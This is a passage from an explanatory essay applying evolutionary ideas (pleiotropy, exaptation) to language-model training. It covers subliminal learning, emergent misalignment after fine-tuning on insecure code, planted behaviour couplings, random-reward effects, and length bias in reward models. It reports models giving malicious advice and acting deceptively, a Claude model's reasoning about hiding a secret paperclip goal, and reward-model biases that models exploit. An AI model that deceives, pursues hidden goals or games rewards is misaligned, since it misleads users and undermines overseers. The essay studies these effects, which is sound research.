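Tang and colleagues also asked what in the sequences carried the preference. They replaced every number with one drawn at random from the teacher's overall number frequencies, which removed any pattern in the order. After this change, 40–92% of the transfer remained in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. Much of the signal in Pythia was therefore in these frequencies. In Pythia, the same parameters affect both how often the model produces each number and which animal it prefers, although a person would see no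 connection between the two.

Not every case of subliminal learning is pleiotropy. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues trained students to match the teacher's probabilities for its ten most likely next tokens. This can directly train a student to give "bear" a higher probability, even if the text never mentions a bear. When they removed 43 animal-name tokens from the loss, transfer fell sharply but stayed above the control level. The lost transfer probably came from direct training on the preference. The rest could be pleiotropy, although some of the tokens left in the loss may also have been related to bears.

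A student can also acquire a trait similar to its teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers instructions such as "My favorite color is emerald" and measured how training on their outputs changed a student's preference for each of 30 colours. They did the same for animals and cities. Training on the emerald teacher's outputs could raise the student's probability of "green" by a larger factor than its probability of "emerald". In 678 of 900 evaluations, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. In 508 of those, a trait from the same group, such as a colour of similar hue, gained more than the teacher's own.

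Zhao and Zhong arrange these effects in a table, where the entries for two different traits resemble the covariances in G. They do not make this comparison, and it is imperfect because G is symmetric, while in the table emerald can raise green more than green raises emerald. This is unsurprising, since the students train on numbers associated with a trait and not on the trait itself.

### Persona vectors

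Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that narrow fine-tuning can shift a model's persona broadly. They looked for these shifts in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They ran a model with a system prompt that told it to be evil and again with one that told it to be kind, and took the difference between the activations as a "persona vector" (as described by Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026, in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*).

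Such a vector suggests how pleiotropy might work. If many dispositions depend on one direction in the activations, any parameter change that moves activations along that direction will shift all of those dispositions.

Zhao and Zhong found some support for this idea. They recorded how an instruction such as the one about emerald changed the teacher's activations, and added 0.3 times that change to the activations of a student that had not yet trained on the teacher's outputs. The resulting shifts in preference correlated with those caused by training, with coefficients from 0.35 to 0.81 across twelve settings. Directions in the activations therefore predict a good deal about which preferences move together, but leave much unexplained, especially for preferences about trees.

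### Emergent misalignment

The most discussed case of a narrow change with broad effects is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code for users who had not asked for it. The models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed harmful preferences in conversations unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code did not do this. Neither did models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the effect.

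Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why the models did not just learn to write bad code. They compared general misalignment with a narrow version confined to the domain of the training data. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the comparison showed that the general solution is much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. The general solution also had a lower loss. The finding agrees with the two-parameter example, in which keeping a change narrow took a longer step, though the example covers a single step and the finding covers whole training runs.

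Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, which vary the size of the training steps over time. They looked for a run that fitted the advice equally well but stayed clearly better aligned elsewhere, and found none. They acknowledge that the runs may all have ended up at the same solution, so a narrower one might still exist.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about gradients in *Follow the Gradient*. They compared the gradient of each of 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones with the gradients of harmful, non-coding answers from a misaligned model. In a random pair of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure example's gradient was more similar to those of the harmful answers 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model and 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model, compared with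 50% by chance. However, both models had already been fine-tuned on insecure code, which could partly explain the similarity.

Li and colleagues dispute that emergent misalignment amounts to acquiring an evil persona. Before fine-tuning a model, they measured how far its activations for each test prompt were from its average activations for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the more distant prompts produced answers that were less evil, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They found no such pattern when they used system prompts to make a model act out a persona.

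They also question whether a single direction underlies all cases. In an OLMo model, the directions associated with bad medical advice and risky financial advice were similar, with an average cosine of 0.77 (1 would mean identical directions). The directions for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, with a cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. Rewriting the same content in another format, such as medical advice as code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) likewise found that misalignment depends heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data.

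These results count against one evil persona behind every case, but they fit well with the tangent kernel. Reddy and colleagues explain that a layer's gradient is a sum of products, one for each token, of the activations entering the layer and the error signal coming back to it. For a single token from each of two texts, the inner product of the layer's gradients is therefore

(x₁ · x₂)(d₁ · d₂),

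where x stands for the activations and d for the error signals. Training on one text has a larger effect on the other when the layer receives similar activations for both. That would explain why misalignment weakens with distance, although Li and colleagues do not derive their result this way.

### Where a coupling comes from

The inner product of two behaviours' gradients measures how strongly the behaviours move together, but cannot show why they do. They might share parameters because the same pretraining texts displayed both, because both need the same skill, because of the network's random initial parameters, or because reward during an earlier stage of training linked them.

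In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created links between behaviours themselves, so they knew where the links came from. They wrote 1,000 documents about Ducky, a fictional character who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from keeping their human friends. They mixed these documents with ordinary web text and trained a model to predict the mixture, but the model did not noticeably show either behaviour. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers in the rubber-duck style, none of them about friendship, and it began to urge users to let their friendships lapse.

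Across three such characters and two models, the behaviour that the fine-tuning did not target appeared in 23–93% of test answers. It never appeared in models trained without the documents or without the fine-tuning. When Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned on a different behaviour, such as an interest in chemistry instead of a character's interest in quantum mechanics, the untargeted behaviour appeared in at most 10% of answers, so it was not a general effect of further training.

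This experiment complicates the contrast between hitchhiking and pleiotropy. The two behaviours occurred together in the documents, as hitchhiking requires, but only one occurred in the later fine-tuning data. Balancing the fine-tuning data could not have prevented the effect, because the correlation was already stored in the parameters. A similar history might explain other unintended pairings, such as when a model trained to be warmer also becomes more sycophantic.

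Hahm and colleagues did not measure gradients. Fine-tuning brought out the second behaviour, but a system prompt that asked only for the first behaviour also did so, in 45–56% of answers, without changing any parameters. The model may have learned that the two behaviours belong to one character and then continued in that character, which would be consistent with the persona account.

The links can also form chains. Hahm and colleagues added documents about another character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. None of the documents combined rubber ducks and whisky, but after fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of test answers.

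## Exaptation: reinforcement learning reuses what pretraining built

In the rubber-duck experiment, a little fine-tuning brought out habits the model had learned from earlier documents. Reinforcement learning may similarly put what pretraining built to new use. Biologists call a structure that acquires a new use an exaptation.

### Feathers before flight

Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, noticed that biologists used "adaptation" in two senses. Some meant a feature that natural selection built for its present role, while others meant any feature that helps an organism now, whatever its origin. Gould and Vrba kept the word for the first sense and proposed "exaptation" for a useful feature that evolved for another use, or for no use, and later took on its current role.

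Gould and Vrba's main example is feathers. In a common account, which they use without claiming it is true, feathers first spread because they kept the ancestors of birds warm. Larger feathers on the arms then helped these animals catch insects, and flight came later. If so, feathers are an exaptation for flight. Gould and Vrba wrote that a feathered running dinosaur ancestral to birds would confirm this, and palaeontologists have since found many feathered dinosaurs that could not fly.

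Once birds flew, selection for flight changed their feathers further. Gould and Vrba call such changes secondary adaptations. By contrast, the black heron spreads its wings to shade shallow water, which helps it see fish, but its wings appear no different from those of related herons that don't hunt this way.

*Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, argues that a change of function needs no new word because adaptation normally modifies older structures, as when selection modified penguins' wings for swimming. Gould and Vrba agree that most complex features have a mixed history. But the term is useful for asking which period of selection shaped which part of a trait, and a language model's training has periods with very different signals.

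By inference from biology, an exaptation in a network is a trait that pretraining built because it helped predict text and that now helps the model earn reward. Each possible history of a trait implies something different about the base model, the network as it is right after pretraining.

| History of the trait | Biological example | What the base model should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Reused unchanged | The heron's wings | The same behaviour, perhaps rarely or only under certain prompts |
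| Reused, then refined | Feathers in flying birds | A cruder version, or some of its parts |
| Newly built | An organ with no precursor | Neither the behaviour nor its parts |

These predictions need a limit on the number of attempts, because a language model gives every text some probability and would eventually produce anything.

### Many attempts at the same problem

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

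1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 92% chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts.

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and several sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. They gave the base models and their trained versions the same prompts, without worked examples. The main trained versions had been rewarded only for correct final answers. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every benchmark. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. Tests on programming and visual problems gave similar results.

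Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Average success on a single attempt rises from 2% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from about 99% to 50%.

The base models might have guessed some correct answers, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in one benchmark. The base model and the trained model had each solved 25 of these problems. The base model had reasoned validly at least once on 24 of its 25, and the trained model on 23. Guessing is also unlikely to produce programs that pass every test.

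Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning already existed in the base models, which would be reuse without change. Their pass@k results support this better than their comparison of the probabilities the base model assigned to the trained model's answers, because that comparison covered only two problems. Pass@k can also detect new abilities. A Qwen model fine-tuned on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, scored higher than its base model however many attempts both had.

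Reinforcement learning can build abilities from scratch, since networks with random initial parameters have learned superhuman chess that way. It is less clear whether this happens in language models. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites evidence on both sides. Guo and colleagues found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, whereas Donoway and colleagues found that small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire the ability from scratch.

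Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that reinforcement learning with correct rewards raised a Qwen model's performance on randomly generated arithmetic above its base model's ceiling. On another benchmark, they treated success within 16 attempts as a plausible ceiling. If they used the same measure for arithmetic, their result is compatible with that of Yue and colleagues, whose base models often needed more than 16 attempts to match the models trained with reinforcement learning.

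Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake the base model. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still did better at large k. Their results, though good evidence about those training runs, are weak evidence about the much larger ones developers have carried out since.

### Random rewards

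A reward decided by coin flips does not covary with any property of an answer, so the covariance theorem predicts that training on it will change nothing on average. But in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding incorrect answers raised it by 24.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse.

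*Spurious Rewards* traces the effect to a bias in GRPO, a training algorithm that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same problem. GRPO updates the model several times on each batch of answers, and "clipping" stops these updates from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion, such as 20%.

If a token starts with a probability of 0.1, clipping stops upward pushes at 0.12 and downward pushes at 0.08. If it starts at 0.9, downward pushes stop at 0.72, but the upward limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach. Random rewards push up and down equally often, but for this token clipping blocks only some of the downward pushes. Tokens that were already very probable therefore tend to become more probable.

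Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math wrote many of its solutions in the style of Python code, without running any, and these solutions were more often correct. On this account, when the model was trained with a random reward, the algorithm strengthened this habit and accuracy rose with it. That reward selected for nothing, and the code style was not a byproduct either, because it was not tied to anything that raised the score. A trait's increase during reinforcement learning therefore does not show that the reward caused it, even indirectly.

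Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised MATH-500. When they gave it only the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and gave the correct answer for 53.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On incomplete problems from a newer benchmark, the Qwen model reproduced none of the missing text and answered 2% correctly.

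Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on the random arithmetic, which it could not have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards produced no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged its performance. They conclude that memorisation explains the earlier gains. The audit makes it hard to attribute the MATH-500 gains to improved reasoning, but the arithmetic test doesn't isolate memorisation, because long calculations differ from MATH-500 problems in other ways. For example, a habit of writing code-like solutions might help less with long calculations.

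Prompting can produce a similar gain without training. The follow-up *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format made the base model much less accurate, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy it had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that to support a claim of improved reasoning, a trained model should at least beat the base model prompted with a few worked examples.

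Later work has not settled the cause. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied a model's outputs are, and says its training data does not overlap with Qwen's. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews three competing explanations: the clipping bias, memorisation, and the general strength of the starting model. Gains have also appeared outside the Qwen family, which counts against any explanation specific to Qwen. The review could not choose among the three explanations because the studies differ too much in prompts, clipping and models.

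*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) separates some of these factors. Two versions of a model changed by different amounts when they trained on identical answers with identical random rewards, so the starting parameters mattered. The prompt mattered too, since training OLMo, Qwen and Llama models on strings of random tokens gave sharply different results depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the tokens.

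The three explanations differ about what the model reuses. If the model reuses a style of solution, the base model had an ability that it often failed to use. If it reuses memorised answers, the higher score may not reflect any mathematical ability.

### Old parts in a new behaviour

Comparing models' outputs can miss reuse inside the network. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied backtracking, in which a model writes something like "Wait" and tries another approach. The study compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.

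They ran the fine-tuned model's reasoning through both networks and recorded the activations shortly before each backtrack. For each network, they subtracted the average activations from these to get one direction. The two directions were similar, with a cosine of 0.74. Adding either direction to the fine-tuned model's activations made it backtrack more, but adding either to the base model's activations did not.

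The direction taken from the base model did not directly make the word "wait" more probable, so it seems to represent something more abstract that fine-tuning connected to backtracking. The black heron is a close parallel. Its wings are old, but Gould and Vrba regard the nervous control that spreads them over the water as an adaptation for fishing. The trait counts as reused if one means the wings and as new if one means the behaviour.

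Ward and colleagues examined a single fine-tuned model. The direction was often active when the model did not backtrack and sometimes absent when it did, so it can be only part of the mechanism. Because the model had learned from another model's text rather than from a reward, the result shows that later training can build a new behaviour partly from old representations, but not that reinforcement learning did so. Backtracking was also not new in every model family, since Yue and colleagues found reflective reasoning in correct solutions from a base model.

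### The Assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, apply the idea of reuse to a model's whole personality. In their persona selection model, a network learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, because predicting a story or an argument requires modelling the people in it. Post-training, meaning all the later training, then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. They compare this to how evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes in different vertebrates.

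Some of their evidence is behaviour that probably nobody rewarded. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine, promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and red tie. When Claude Opus 4's reasoning began with words about hiding a secret goal, the model went on to say that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from discussions of AI takeover.

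Marks and colleagues find it "extremely implausible" that Claude's post-training encouraged this goal, and they are unaware of anything in post-training that directly encourages expressions of emotion. They are well placed to know, but they do not report scoring such answers with the signals used in training. A reward model could favour a warm "we" without anyone having intended it, though the paperclip goal is much harder to explain that way.

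Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. Descriptions of a character can therefore affect how a model behaves when it plays that character.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant character in the activations of three open models. They had each model answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and averaged its activations for each role. In all three models, the direction along which the roles differed most ran from fantastical characters to professional ones. The activations for each model's ordinary answers lay near the professional end.

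The Assistant axis is the difference between a model's average activations for ordinary answers and for role-playing ones. Pushing activations away from the Assistant end made models more likely to abandon their usual identity. With this change, a Qwen model prompted to act as an economist wrote that it was born in São Paulo, though it normally described itself as a language model.

To test whether the axis existed before post-training, Lu and colleagues extracted it from the post-trained versions of two models and used it to steer the base versions as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant end produced more completions describing therapists and consultants, and fewer describing people with a religious purpose. They infer that the Assistant comes mainly from helpful human characters and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training.

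Marks and colleagues cite this as evidence that the same axis exists in the base models, but that claim is somewhat stronger than the experiment supports. A direction taken from a trained model can have a meaningful effect in a base model without having been especially important there. Lu and colleagues also ran Gemma's base version on the role-playing answers and found nearly identical main directions, which is better evidence. But the trained version had written those answers, so the differences between roles were already in the text.

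### What selection of a persona leaves out

In the strictest version of this view, training only shifts probability among characters the base model could already simulate. This resembles the exact solution for penalised reinforcement learning, which only reweights existing answers. Marks and colleagues think this version is too strong. Researchers have found internal features that exist only in post-trained models, many of them related to refusals or to questions about the model's emotions. In one study, though, such features made up less than 1% of the total.

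Marks and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user said they would pose a harmless probability problem if a coin came up heads and make a request to poison a city's water if it came up tails. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants, the base model typically gave heads and tails about equal probability. Post-training therefore changed what the model predicted outside the Assistant's own replies. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into other text, but they also consider that the network may have preferences of its own.

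The view is hard to refute. Marks and colleagues count human-like behaviour in its favour, but attribute many errors no person would make, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", to the network's limited ability to portray the Assistant. That explanation may be correct, but Gould and Lewontin criticised adaptive stories for this kind of flexibility. The evidence from inside networks may also be skewed, because researchers may find representations that come from human text easier to interpret. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and say they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account covers.

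### The reward explains the use and the text explains the form

If the Assistant is an exaptation, the model behaves like a helpful professional rather than a bard because helpful answers were rewarded, but it learned what a helpful professional is like from the pretraining text, including details that never affected a reward. Writing "our ancestors" would then be a byproduct of the reward for helpfulness, if the phrase itself does not raise the score. But the phrase was a rewarded trait relative to the pretraining loss, as "goblin" was relative to the fine-tuning loss.

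Some features inherited from pretraining may appear only in situations that reinforcement learning never covered. The paperclip answer could be one example, and some talk of self-preservation might be another. No reward would have directly favoured or discouraged such behaviour, so studying the reward alone would not show what form it takes.

One can test this division by changing the pretraining text while keeping post-training the same. Tice and colleagues (2026) increased the share of pretraining text that described AI systems behaving well or badly, and the assistants behaved correspondingly better or worse after post-training. Another test would start from one base model and vary the reward. If post-training reuses a character unchanged, a different reward should change how often the character appears but not what it is like.

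The longer selection for flight continued, the less the shape of feathers depended on their earlier role in keeping animals warm. More reinforcement learning could likewise make a model's character depend less on its pretraining text. Marks and colleagues expect larger-scale post-training to make models less similar to their base versions. But they had not noticed their account becoming less useful for predicting behaviour during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training.

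## Tests that separate rewarded traits from byproducts, worked on answer length

Language models often write longer answers after reinforcement learning. The reward may rise with length itself, or with information that takes more words to give. Long answers may also only accompany something else that scores well, or the training algorithm may favour them whatever they score. Six kinds of test help distinguish these explanations. Answer length is a convenient trait to test because a program can simply count words, while counting caveats or compliments requires judging what qualifies as one.

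### Regressing reward on length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with RLHF on three datasets of compared answers. In WebGPT, people chose between answers to general questions. In Stack, the choices came from votes on a technical question site. RLCD consisted of dialogues in which a model had written both the better and the worse replies.

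Researchers grouped answers from before and after training into 20-token ranges of length and measured how much the average reward rose within each group. This holds length roughly fixed, as a regression that includes length does.

| Dataset | Average tokens before training | Average tokens after | Share of the reward gain at fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% |
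| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came with longer answers. Length and reward also had an average correlation of 0.72 among eight answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts do not explain the link.

The 2% figure is imprecise because WebGPT answers from before and after training overlapped so little in length that few groups contained many of both. When a stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, the share at fixed length was 15%.

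More seriously, the selection gradient for length, like any selection gradient, includes the effects of unmeasured traits correlated with length, such as how much information an answer contains.

Singhal and colleagues also trained models with a reward that depended only on length and was highest at a set target. On WebGPT, simulated judges preferred this model's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with the learned reward. Any preference the judges had for long answers does not fully explain this result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave a win rate of only 48%, even though those answers averaged 141 tokens and the length-trained model's averaged 118. Since the reward did not measure quality, the remaining improvement looks like a byproduct of the reward for length. Without the KL penalty, the win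 rate fell to 53%, so the penalty may have helped by discouraging repetitive padding.

Newer reward models can be biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) paired a wrong answer with a correct one for each of a set of school mathematics problems. The wrong answers averaged 184 words and the correct ones 171. A language model then padded the correct answers to an average of 477 words. An older reward model scored the original correct answers above the wrong ones no more often than chance, but usually scored the padded ones higher. Several newer models favoured the correct answers less often after padding. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. Any claim that reward models favour length should therefore specify which model it covers.

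### Rewriting an answer and rescoring it

One example of the second test is to pad an answer and score it again. OpenAI's audit of the Nerdy reward did not include this kind of test. Language models can make thousands of such edits, but the edits often change more than the trait being tested.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found a way to correct for this. They want to estimate

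effect of a trait = average of [r(x, answer with the trait) − r(x, answer without it)],

where the two answers are otherwise identical. If the original answer has the trait, a language model first removes it and then, in a second rewrite, puts it back. RATE compares the scores of the two rewrites and ignores the original. Both versions have been through the rewriter, so its unrequested changes should cancel out on average.

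They tested this on film reviews, using the trait of starting with a vowel, which should make no difference to the score. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. The rewriter changed its opening to a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. The second rewrite restored the vowel but not the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowered the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero.

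When Reber and colleagues applied RATE to several leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested. They conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. One of the reward models was built partly to reduce another's length bias, and its improvement was also smaller than the simple comparison suggested.

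The correction assumes that the rewriter's stray changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they affect the score equally whether or not the answer has the trait. The first assumption is doubtful for length. A model may remove facts when it shortens an answer, then add only filler when it lengthens the answer again. RATE would then measure the effect of wordiness and miss the effect of the information that longer answers usually contain.

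Whether favouring longer answers is a mistake depends on what the extra length contains. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five language models as judges of answers, a task similar to scoring them. When the shorter answer was a truncated version of the longer one, all five chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. When the longer answer contained added filler, some judges still favoured it, but Claude and GPT-4o penalised it. A judge can therefore favour the longer answer in the first comparison and the shorter one in the second without being inconsistent.

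Rescoring also tests only the reward model. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivity to a trait affects the behaviour of a model trained with it.

### Retraining with the link broken or the trait penalised

A test that takes more compute is to change the training and run it again. In all three datasets that Singhal and colleagues used, the preferred answer was more often the longer one, from 56% of pairs in WebGPT to 63% in RLCD. They discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often at each difference in length, then trained new reward models on the remaining pairs.

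| Dataset | Correlation of length and reward, before and after balancing | Accuracy of the reward model, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72, −0.13 | 61.5%, 52.6% |
| Stack | 0.55, −0.09 | 70%, 61.9% |
| RLCD | 0.67, 0.62 | 80%, 73.1% |

The result was clearest on Stack, where the model trained with the balanced reward wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 257 under the original reward and 203 before reinforcement learning. The simulated judges preferred the balanced-reward model's answers to the original-reward model's 57% of the time. The imbalance in the data therefore helped cause the growth in length, and the growth was not necessary for better answers.

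On WebGPT, balancing left a reward model barely better than chance, so it would have meant little if answers had not grown longer. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation. Balancing the lengths doesn't remove traits that go with length, and it leaves fewer training examples. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a more targeted method, which rewrites the rejected answer in some pairs to add a trait such as jargon or extra length. This gives the reward model training examples in which an answer with the trait is rejected.

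Another test is to penalize length during reinforcement learning. A large enough penalty will suppress a trait whatever its origin, so shorter answers alone are little evidence of why the model used to write long ones. The effect on the original reward is more informative. If length had merely accompanied a rewarded trait, the model should be able to write shorter answers and keep the same reward. On RLCD, a penalty reduced answers from 94 tokens to 72, and the reward fell from 5.5 to 5.2. On the other two datasets, training with the penalty did not raise the reward. Length, or something the model could not easily separate from it, evidently helped earn the reward.

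A length penalty can also produce new byproducts. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with one of the newer reward models and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per hundred tokens. The penalty shortened the answers, but the model expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and open-ended accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause these changes.

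They explain this as pressure moving from length to another trait that the reward favours. Fein and colleagues had found that all five of their reward models, including this one, scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when the same answers included an expression of doubt. A simpler mechanism may also have contributed, since removing "I'm not entirely sure, but" makes an answer shorter. If so, confident wording would itself raise the penalised score, making it a rewarded trait under the new signal even though nobody wanted it.

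Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scoring a fixed collection of answers cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias to another trait or overcorrects. One common correction estimates how strongly the reward depends on length in such a collection and subtracts that amount. This makes the estimated dependence zero in that collection, but the retrained model writes different answers, for which the reward may still depend on length. They therefore recommend measuring several traits in the retrained model's own answers. They reviewed 30 published correction methods and found that none had been reported with the evidence needed to show that it removed a bias rather than moving it to another trait.

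### Comparing the model with earlier versions

The fourth test is to check for the trait in the model before reward-based training and in checkpoints saved during it. In Singhal's experiments, this comparison shows that the WebGPT model's long answers appeared during reinforcement learning. It can also show that a trait existed before that training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, became known for stopping to reconsider its work with words like "wait". Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave its base model 500 mathematics problems and found that it already did this. Reinforcement learning made the habit more frequent.

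An unsuitable prompt format can distort the comparison, as it did in some of the work on random rewards. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 0% on five mathematics benchmarks with the format used for R1-Zero and 38.2% with no format. An unfamiliar format could also affect length by making a base model stop early or ramble.

Even a fair comparison shows only that a trait became more common. Checkpoints also show when it did, such as whether answers grew longer while the reward was rising or kept growing after it levelled off. That timing became important in a dispute about reasoning models.

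### Two explanations of longer reasoning

R1-Zero's answers became steadily longer as DeepSeek trained it. Many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason more thoroughly. If longer reasoning makes a correct final answer more likely, a reward for correct answers also selects for length, just as selecting lambs for a higher August weight favours a higher birth weight.

Liu and colleagues pointed to another possible cause in GRPO, the algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same question. Leaving out clipping, its update is

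change in parameters = η · (1/G) · Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) · Aᵢ · Σₜ ∇ log π(tokenᵢₜ | prompt and earlier tokens),

with

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group).

G is the number of answers in the group, Lᵢ is the number of tokens in answer i, and Rᵢ is its reward. The algorithm divides each answer's credit or blame by its length.

Suppose half of the answers to a question are correct and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so A is +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones.

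| Answer | Weight per token with the divisor | Weight per token without it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.01 | −1 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −1 |
| Correct, 100 tokens | +0.01 | +1 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +0.001 | +1 |

With the divisor, each token of the short wrong answer gets ten times the penalty of a token in the long one. If the two wrong answers are identical for 99 tokens, after which one stops and the other continues, training pushes against stopping ten times as hard as against continuing, so the model becomes more likely to continue. For two correct answers, the same arithmetic makes the model more likely to stop. Without the divisor, the two choices get equal pushes, which cancel out if the model was equally likely to make either.

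On this account, the update rule causes the length of wrong answers, so that length is neither a rewarded trait nor a byproduct. In the clipping explanation, the update rule also caused the gains under random rewards.

To test the account, Liu and colleagues replaced the divisor with a constant and retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. Answers still became longer as the reward rose, but they largely stopped growing when the reward was improving more slowly, whereas they kept growing under the original algorithm. Wrong answers to benchmark questions also became much shorter, with no overall loss of accuracy.

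So each explanation seems to account for part of the growth. The divisor cannot have caused the increase that occurred without it, and the usefulness of longer reasoning does not easily explain an increase that continues with little improvement in reward. However, the new version also left out the division by the standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. Hard questions probably get many of the longest wrong answers, so some of the difference could have come from this second change.

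Other results fit the account of the divisor. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simplified form of the training produced longer outputs when it used both correct and wrong answers than with correct ones alone. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared the accuracy of models trained on only correct or only wrong answers, and found the same pattern with and without the divisor. The divisor may therefore affect output length more than reasoning ability.

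Earlier studies had found the same growth with PPO, whose formula contains no such divisor. But Liu and colleagues checked five popular open implementations of PPO and found that all of them divided by answer length anyway. The growth under PPO is therefore weaker independent support than it had seemed for the idea that longer reasoning is useful. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends removing the divisor when answers become longer without becoming more accurate.

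The growth that remains could still include habits that merely accompany good reasoning. R1-Zero reconsidered its work more often than its base model did, but the answers in which it did so were not necessarily more accurate. A more direct test would be to cut the model's reasoning short at different points and ask for a final answer. The reward depends only on that answer, so length is a rewarded trait here only if the extra reasoning makes the answer more likely to be correct.

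### Tracing the habit to training examples

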